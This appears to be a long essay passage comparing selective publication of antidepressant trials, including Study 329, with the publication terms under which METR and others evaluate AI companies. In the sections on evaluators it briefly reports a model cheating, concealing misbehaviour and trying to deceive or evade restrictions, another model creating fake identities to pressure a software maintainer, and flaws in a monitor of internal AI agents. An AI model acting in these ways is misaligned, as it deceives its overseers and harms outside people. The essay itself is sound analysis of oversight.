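The average effect size was 0.31 across all the FDA's trials and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' advantage over placebo would have been about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals. The published effect was larger than the effect in the FDA's data for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

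The FDA's figures for the published trials alone average 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the inflation therefore came from leaving trials out, and the remaining 0.04 came from how the articles reported the trials they covered.

When Turner's team combined the FDA's data for each drug, all 12 antidepressants worked better than placebo, but by less than a careful reader of the journals would have believed. The team may have slightly overstated how many trials went unpublished, because it did not count articles that covered several trials at once. Medical News Today reported that some of those responding to the study said they post trial results on their own websites. Those postings would have helped a determined researcher more than a doctor who relied on journals.

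### Whether reporting improved

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials were again evenly split, with 15 positive and 15 negative. Journals published all 15 positive trials accurately. They reported 7 of the negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The newer paper counts 4 of 37 older trials, and the original 3 of 36.) The inflation in apparent benefit was half as large, 0.05 instead of 0.10, and it disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved.

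The drugs varied widely around this average. Journals published every trial of the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, in a form that matched the FDA's view. For vilazodone, the FDA's files contained seven trials, of which journals had published only the two positive ones. The other five were negative, so a doctor reading about the drug in journals would have seen only positive results.

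Two negative trials of the fourth drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article. The article pooled the two trials and handled dropouts with a different method, which made the result significant. It reported the individual failures on the fifth page of the results section.

The newer trials took place after legislators and journals had begun to require public registration. Turner's team think those reforms probably helped, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting anyway. The problem persists, and the physician Kennedy described a recent example in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*. Kennedy argued in November 2026 that the American Journal of Psychiatry had published a trial of a newer antidepressant as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative, and set out the discrepancies in a letter to the journal.

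Turner's comparisons cover only whether the drugs worked, not how often companies left out or played down side effects. Side effects are the closer parallel to safety findings in AI research, and the most thoroughly documented example of underreporting them is a single trial.

### Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in a trial of 275 depressed adolescents aged 12 to 18. Doctors at 12 North American centres randomly assigned them to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry published the results under the names of Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 others. They concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

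The company's own staff had acknowledged in an internal document from 1998 that the trial had not shown the drug to work in young people, and they planned to publish the favourable parts of the trial. The document became public in 2004, the same year New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

A medical writing firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information, worked on the paper for the company. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, the firm's writer produced every draft from a summary of the company's final report, with limited input from the named authors. The published paper thanked her for "editorial assistance". The authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten. Half of the schools in Mello's survey would have allowed contracts that let a sponsor draft the paper,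 so such an arrangement would not necessarily have broken a university's rules.

Doctors in a trial describe possible side effects in their own words, and someone then sorts these descriptions into standard categories. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how some events in Study 329 that later researchers classed as suicidality had been put in a milder category, mood lability. A reader of the Study 329 paper would have seen a number beside that term and had no reason to think of suicide attempts.

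Fourteen years later, Joanna Le Noury and other outside researchers obtained the trial's data from GlaxoSmithKline, reanalysed it according to the original protocol and published the results as *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They found that neither paroxetine nor imipramine did significantly better than placebo on any of the protocol's main or secondary measures, as Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* reported. They also found clinically significant increases in harm in the paroxetine group, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

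The second analysis also had weaknesses. The team saw the doctors' original forms for only about a third of the patients, and had to judge whether vague descriptions referred to suicidal behaviour. Some of the team had also criticised the 2001 paper for years. But the finding that the drug did not work depended much less on judgement, because it was based on measures the company had chosen before the trial began.

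In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including the allegation that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The journal did not flag the article until 30 September 2025, when it added an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a review continues. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), the notice came shortly after the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and publisher, and other researchers had by then cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, ruling that Murgatroyd had no standing. In early April the journal had still not announced the outcome of its review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study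 329’* (2026).

The results of Study 329 appeared in a respected journal within a few years, so nobody suppressed the study in the ordinary sense, and a count of unpublished trials would not include it. The outside team could correct the record only because a protocol existed and the company eventually shared the data.

### Contracts, authors and journals as causes

Authors and journals have their own reasons to prefer positive results, so these findings suggest that company contracts may have made the medical literature too favourable, but do not prove it.

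Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices report favourable results more often than other studies do. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, pooled 75 papers that compared the two groups. The sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. The usual measures of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. The reviewers had too few papers to tell whether results on side effects also differed.

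But a company can obtain favourable results without interfering with the paper. It can test only the drugs it expects to succeed, or compare its drug with a rival drug given at too low a dose. The reviewers could not separate the effects of these choices from those of selective publication, and they did not examine contracts.

All 74 trials in Turner's 2008 study were company trials, so it offers no comparison with trials that had no commercial sponsor. Turner's team also did not know why some trials were unpublished. The companies may never have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them.

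Journals probably share some of the blame, because editors like striking results and researchers know it. But Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, said the journal had been making "a conscious effort" to publish more negative trials since 2002, and a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative (KFF Health News, *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*). One prominent journal's record doesn't show what the others did, and most of the articles in Turner's older group came from before that effort.

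In his *NLM complaint* (2026) to the US National Library of Medicine, Murgatroyd alleges that several reviewers for the journal that published Study 329 raised concerns before publication about the drug's effectiveness and the reporting of side effects, and that the published article did not address them. If this is true, the reviewers caught the problems and the editors published the article anyway.

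Researchers favour positive results even without a company's encouragement. Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that the same bias seems to exist in the social and physical sciences, where drug companies have no role. Many medical researchers were also willing to give sponsors more control than their universities would. When Mello, Studdert and Clarridge surveyed medical school researchers and administrators, a relatively large share of those who ran trials said they would accept terms giving the sponsor considerable control over how results reached the public.

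The data that Kasenda's team collected allow a rough test of whether companies' review rights reduced publication. Journals published 61% of the trials in which the company could review or reject manuscripts, compared with 72% of the trials with no such constraint. But only 39 trials were in the second group, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The groups also differed in other ways, since researchers rather than companies had sponsored most of the unconstrained trials. Kasenda's team found that 60% of all company-sponsored trials had been published, the same share as for researcher-sponsored trials.

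Companies could still have withheld results even if contract terms were only weakly linked to publication. In many of these trials, the sponsor owned the data, employed the statisticians and had its own staff among the authors. Such a company can leave a trial unpublished by doing nothing, and no academic at a single hospital has enough data to publish it instead. The company would need a contractual right to approve publication only when dealing with a researcher like Dong, who had run the whole study herself and held all the results.

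## What evaluators of AI companies have been allowed to publish

Evaluators of AI models, much like one hospital in a multi-site drug trial, know only what they measured themselves and what the company chose to show them, while the company has everything else. There is no equivalent of the FDA's trial files for AI, so outsiders learn what companies let evaluators publish mostly from the evaluators. METR includes notes about this in its reports, so readers can follow how its terms have changed.

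### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

In its first work with AI companies, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later explained that it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs", and said that nobody should think of it as having audited either model. In practice, it needed each company's approval to publish its findings. OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its system card, the document in which a developer sets out a new model's abilities and risks. The card included some important limits of the work: the testers could not fine-tune the model, and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

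By 2025 METR was writing its own public reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had the right to approve those on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Under the informal understanding described earlier, OpenAI would check only for secrets. METR reported that its conclusions had not changed, but it did not present the work as robust oversight. It defended the arrangement as a way to try out evaluation methods "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

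METR cut some material from the GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts in an online comment: details and wording from a checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The cuts are few and unremarkable, as one would expect from a review for confidential information. Omitting the reasoning extracts is still a loss, because another researcher might have interpreted them differently.

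The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report gives a conclusion that rests partly on unpublished evidence. To gauge how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR estimated the length of task they could complete half the time. The estimate depended partly on how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its released ones. METR assumed a lead of 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then supplied confidential information, which the report did not disclose, and METR wrote that it could now be more confident in its upper limit of 20 hours.

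METR also relied on several assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and told readers that it had not independently verified them.

Apart from the review, METR had very little time to find anything for that report, and complete freedom to publish would not have changed this. It first received a version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

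OpenAI approved some unflattering material. The GPT-5.6 Sol report described the model's cheating, its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. This is decent evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. But METR's reassuring conclusion, that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, was harder to check. The cheating had made METR's own measurements unreliable, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which the report did not list.

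### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In METR's early work on Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, Anthropic wrote a report on the dangers of its own models and METR published a review of it. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and METR agreed.

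Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed the company's interest in secrecy, and whether any redaction was relevant to a point on which METR disagreed with the report. It found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text.

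METR objected to only one set of cuts. Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models, which METR thought was important to the argument. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. The final report still omits the numbers, but it tells readers what kind of evidence Anthropic had and that an outsider has seen it.

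The exchange also changed METR's review. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In the meantime, Anthropic had fixed some of the problems and METR had added a few new ones. Peer review ought to work this way, but readers who see only the final documents will think the company's first attempt was better than it was. METR prevented this by publishing the earlier counts. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assurances.

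Anthropic's access arrangements did not stop METR from publishing an unfavourable review of the company's February 2026 report. METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI speeding up AI research and judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

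This time Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. The report still relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and the survey, whose results Anthropic only summarised. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A company that writes its own report can leave out a table without having to redact anything.

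### The four-company pilot

In May 2026 METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, the result of its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR wrote a private report for each company and could then publish only the non-public information that the company agreed to disclose. Under a redaction right, by contrast, a company has to identify what it wants removed. Until it agreed to disclosure, a company could also leave the study silently, for any reason. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It told them that it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in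 response to their comments.

The redaction summary given to readers stated that METR had found no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from those noted in the report. METR decided what counted as important. It admitted that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not mention these removals because the conclusions did not depend on them. A reader skimming the summary could easily think that the companies had removed almost nothing.

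METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected some of its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as most careful editors would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on ability or safety, though none of the terms it described required this. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because readers of a report on four companies will want to know which is doing worst.

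The other companies had no approval right in May, but this did not become the norm. OpenAI later gave METR updated versions of its pilot answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the report again needed OpenAI's approval. In September, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days to run its own tests. It drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the result (METR, 2026). METR could presumably have refused to sign, so these terms come closest to a comment right. But under a comment right the evaluator makes any changes, and here Anthropic could edit the text itself, so outsiders can't tell which sentences are METR's.

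### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 12 August 2026, METR began its most extensive published assessment of a single company, looking at whether Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's work on the next ones. If they are, each generation could help build its successor faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people outside the company might have little time to react.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and got a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

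METR had exceptional access to internal information from Anthropic, none of which it could have obtained by testing a released product. According to METR's description, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the information included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, the scores of internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

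In exchange, Anthropic got the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR had set out these terms in its general policy the month before.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called that judgement very uncertain too.

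METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR could not describe publicly included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much Anthropic's methods have improved, apart from any increase in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

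Readers can examine one part of the argument, a comparison based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By that measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

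The first explanation would mean that the acceleration at Anthropic was smaller than it looked. Other measurements of Anthropic's progress could help readers choose between the explanations, but Anthropic removed that kind of information. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about bottlenecks. He lists the finding that no bottleneck was observed as one of the report's central conclusions, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

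METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of staff time. But dropping a check leaves no finding to redact, just as cutting off a researcher's data early does. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR mentioned it.

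### What METR could still criticise

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the same redaction right. Anthropic had issued a public risk report in August, and METR had seen the private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

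Part of the disagreement was about how Anthropic had presented its own estimate. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

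Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was the less alarming of two accurate descriptions. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out. If Anthropic had wanted to use its redaction right to protect its reputation, the comparison between the two versions would have been an obvious thing to remove.

### The committee's request for the full report

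The UK House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade asked to see what Anthropic had redacted from a METR safety report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote on 27 November to Pip White, who leads Anthropic's British and Irish operations. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to hand over the complete version or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

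In a letter on 4 December, White (2026) refused to give the committee Anthropic's unredacted report or the omitted information. The only reason White gave for the redactions was that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, which the letter called "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

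Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger on this point. White's reason explains why Anthropic would not want its rivals to read the material, but a committee of MPs is not a rival, and Anthropic had already shown the same material to METR in confidence. The company could reply that a committee might leak, or that MPs would need technical advisers to understand the evidence and each extra reader adds to the risk. White made neither point in the letter. Anthropic refused to show the committee the material as if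 that were the same as publishing it.

### Other evaluators

At least one evaluator besides METR has published unwelcome findings about a company that gave it access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

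As a government body, the UK AI Security Institute might seem better placed than a non-profit to insist on publication. Its testing has produced embarrassing results. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic itself disclosed the incident. The Institute said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm.

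But companies give the Institute access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The model was Mythos 5.1, the same one for which Anthropic could edit METR's summary. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute in this position "has no teeth". The Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, so the companies had not stopped cooperating altogether.

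OpenAI published the result of Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 in its own account of outside testing. Because OpenAI chose to include the result, the case doesn't show what Apollo could have published over the company's objection. SecureBio's ban on redacting unfavourable findings is stronger than the terms METR had at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, as long as METR could tell readers about the redactions.

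### Hidden conclusions and hidden evidence

METR's agreements with AI companies have moved, though not steadily, from letting the companies hide METR's conclusions towards letting them hide only the reasons for those conclusions.

| Assessment | Rights the company held | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and early Claude | Approval, in effect | Nothing without the company's consent |
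| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval | What OpenAI approved, and a note about the approval right |
| Four-company pilot | Redaction and silent exit | Its conclusions, and any redactions it judged important |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Comment, with power to edit | A text that both sides accepted |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction | Its main conclusions, and a description of the missing evidence |

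METR does not report that any of these companies had a separate right to delay publication, though a company with a right to approve publication can delay it by taking a long time to decide.

No published case here shows a company blocking a conclusion about safety. METR has published several conclusions unfavorable to the companies, including that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion and that the company's July models might have crossed a warning threshold. But outsiders can't count missing evaluations the way Turner's team counted missing antidepressant trials, because they have no list to check against. If a company refused approval or left the pilot silently, outsiders would probably never know.

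Hidden evidence is the better documented problem, and it matters most when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means. METR wrote that much of the redacted material at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another group might conclude from the same measurements that the true acceleration was 1.3 or 3. Outside researchers eventually obtained the data for Study 329 and disagreed with its original conclusion. Nobody can do the same for METR's assessment unless Anthropic releases the evidence.

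The distinction between high-level and specific conclusions also depends on what the reader wants to know. METR used an estimate of Anthropic's algorithmic progress as evidence for a broader claim about acceleration. That estimate might be the most useful finding in the report for an economist forecasting how soon AI will change the labour market, or an official deciding how quickly a new law is needed. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic could decide which of the more specific ones others would see.

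## Academics and think tanks working with company data and money

METR mostly studies what AI systems can do and how companies control them. Economists and social scientists want to know how AI affects the people who use it, and much of the evidence is in the companies' own records. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its Economic Research Exchange, which offered selected academics some of its usage data. The goal was "credible, independent evidence" about how AI affects workers, companies and the wider economy.

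### The Economic Research Exchange

The projects last either two to six months or six to twelve. If the monthly stipend runs throughout, a six-month project pays $70,000 in total and a twelve-month project pays $115,000. An economist at a large university could probably raise that much elsewhere, but only OpenAI can supply the data.

Researchers see the data under a non-disclosure agreement. They or their assistants must do the analysis, because OpenAI's economists won't run it for them. This should help their independence, since they will know how they got their numbers, unlike the academics in drug trials who wrote about data that only the sponsor had seen in full.

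OpenAI also expects to follow each project closely. Researchers agree on milestones, such as settling the design, getting the data, finishing an interim analysis and producing a draft. They share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and take part in periodic discussions. OpenAI will therefore usually know about an unwelcome result well before it has a draft to review. It could use that time to correct a mistake or fix a harmful feature. It could also publish its own, more favourable analysis first, as Boots did with Betty Dong's data.

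The promise of independence covers "study design and analysis" but does not mention conclusions or publication. Those fall under the clause quoted earlier, which requires researchers to coordinate any "external publication or public use of findings" with OpenAI for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and appropriate context. An economist could therefore control the entire analysis and still have to work out with OpenAI how to present the results.

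Accuracy and privacy are good reasons for a company to read a draft. If OpenAI had changed the way it sorts conversations into categories in March, a sudden rise in legal work that month might come only from the change, and OpenAI's staff would be the people most likely to notice. A table showing only three users in a small town could identify one of them. Legal compliance is a broader category, because a cautious lawyer can find some risk in most sentences that reflect badly on the company, and "appropriate context" is the broadest of the four grounds.

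OpenAI left the time limit, the question of who settles a disagreement, and other practical details for later. Its call for proposals doesn't specify whether researchers may publish if OpenAI fails to reply, whether a paper must disclose the review, or whether "public use" includes testifying to a legislature. OpenAI requires at least one written output, but this can be a memo, so nobody in the programme has to publish.

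Applicants also had to list analyses that would be out of scope. This discourages researchers from searching the data until something looks striking. But a researcher who found an unexpected harm might need OpenAI's agreement to pursue it.

The call's terms bind nobody until both sides sign an agreement, and the final contracts may be much better. Many universities would refuse an open-ended delay. By August, OpenAI had chosen 14 projects by 19 researchers at institutions including Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Harvard, so some of their contracts may well include a deadline for review. The longest projects could run until mid-2027, and few have had time to test the review process.

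University rules may protect academics less when they join OpenAI. The company has three "economists in residence", who are professors working part-time on its research team, and three visiting doctoral students.

### A contract that anyone can read

Facebook has published the kind of contract that would answer most of these questions. Fortune (2018) reported that when Facebook gave researchers data, it kept the right to veto or edit their papers, although none of the professors interviewed knew of a paper it had prohibited. By 2020, the company was using a public contract that gave it a narrower right.

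Under Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, researchers send the company a draft at least 30 days before publication. Facebook reviews it "solely to identify any Confidential Information or any Personal Data" that the researchers must remove. When the period ends, they may publish, and they can present the same work again without another review. The agreement does not let Facebook require changes on the ground of context.

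The agreement's weak point is its definition of confidential information, which covers any non-public information about Facebook's products, policies, practices or technology that the company has marked or identified as confidential. The publication clause doesn't specify who decides whether a finding is confidential. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

A team at Princeton University turned down Facebook's data in 2021 over similar wording. The researchers wanted to study how campaigns had targeted political advertisements in the 2020 election. According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, they asked whether Facebook would treat information about how campaigns had used its advertising platform as confidential, which would let the company remove it from their paper. They did not want to work for six months and then find that they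 couldn't publish.

Facebook told the researchers, who worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), that it could not negotiate the agreement because its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission dictated the terms. It later conceded that the settlement did not require those terms. Facebook also told Digiday that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed the agreement and that its standard review had not led it to reject any paper. CITP reports that Facebook eventually said the research could go ahead. By then the project had changed direction.

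The Princeton team may have been too pessimistic about how Facebook would use the clause. But it had asked a straightforward question about the main subject of its study, and a clear answer at the start might have saved the project.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's partnership with academics during the 2020 US election is the best-documented precedent for the Exchange. Facebook (2020) announced that outside researchers would study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters' attitudes and behaviour. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its other 15 members.

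The safeguards were unusually strong. Facebook did not pay the academics, and Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that refusing its money "was crucial to our independence". Facebook and the academics recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before the studies began, so that readers could check for missing results. An ethics board approved the work. Facebook could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject a paper. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to watch the whole process and report on it publicly.

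The first four papers appeared in July 2023, about two years later than Facebook had hoped. In some experiments, the researchers changed what volunteers saw, for example by showing posts in chronological order instead of letting Facebook's algorithm rank them, or by removing reshared posts. The changes had little measurable effect on political polarisation over the roughly three months they lasted.

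*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Michael Wagner about his findings. He had by then watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He called the partnership's studies rigorous and trustworthy. The outside academics had the final say on methods, interpretation and the framing of the papers. But Wagner did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

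Meta, Facebook's parent company, let the academics test changes such as a chronological feed, but did not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation. A study limited in this way can show that the existing alternatives do little good, but not whether a better design would help.

Meta also kept the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to such data. The election researchers had refused any financial tie, which was their strongest protection against pressure but left them more dependent on Meta for the numbers. They had to rely on checking Meta's code and watching its staff run analyses on a shared screen.

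The academics could also ask only for data they knew about. One team wanted network data, or records of who was connected to whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After the journal Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

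The order in which the papers were finished may have mattered more to the public than any of this. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they thought these were the least likely to show large effects. The outside academics agreed. The choice had an innocent explanation, because the experiments were quicker to analyse and attractive to leading journals. But when the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions, at least a dozen other papers were still unfinished. Wagner concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers," as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

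Meta had a different view. Its president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had full independence and that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. He added that the experiments supported a growing body of research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation.

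Wagner and the journal Science both thought that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence. Hardly any serious researcher had argued that social media was the only cause of polarisation. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Tucker and Stroud objected. The safeguards did not limit what the company could say about the results afterwards. Tech Policy Press reported that some of the academics publicly disagreed with Meta's account, but many people will have seen only the headlines.

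Academics involved in the project defended the value of the data but warned against using the same model again, according to Times Higher Education. That seems fair, since they could not have changed what thousands of people saw during an election without Meta's cooperation. The project also had one clear advantage over OpenAI's call, because its original rules kept results from Meta's executives until a few weeks before publication. OpenAI's economists expect to see findings during the research, and OpenAI has announced no rule against passing them on.

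### What Meta changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) re-examined the chronological feed experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and found a problem that the safeguards had missed. The original paper, by Andrew Guess and others, compared this feed with Facebook's usual algorithm and found that the algorithm showed people a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content. But the paper did not report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, many of them intended to reduce misinformation about voter fraud.

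Bagchi's team used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so its last 51 of 91 days fell within that period.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed. It would then have made up 5.91% of the algorithmic one, on average. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% on 51 of the 91 days, the share without them would have been

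5.91% ÷ (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) ≈ 6.8%

The ordinary algorithm would then have shown people about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41%. The real correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and other things changed after the election. Guess's team had also warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Even so, readers would want to know that the company had changed the algorithm halfway through the comparison.

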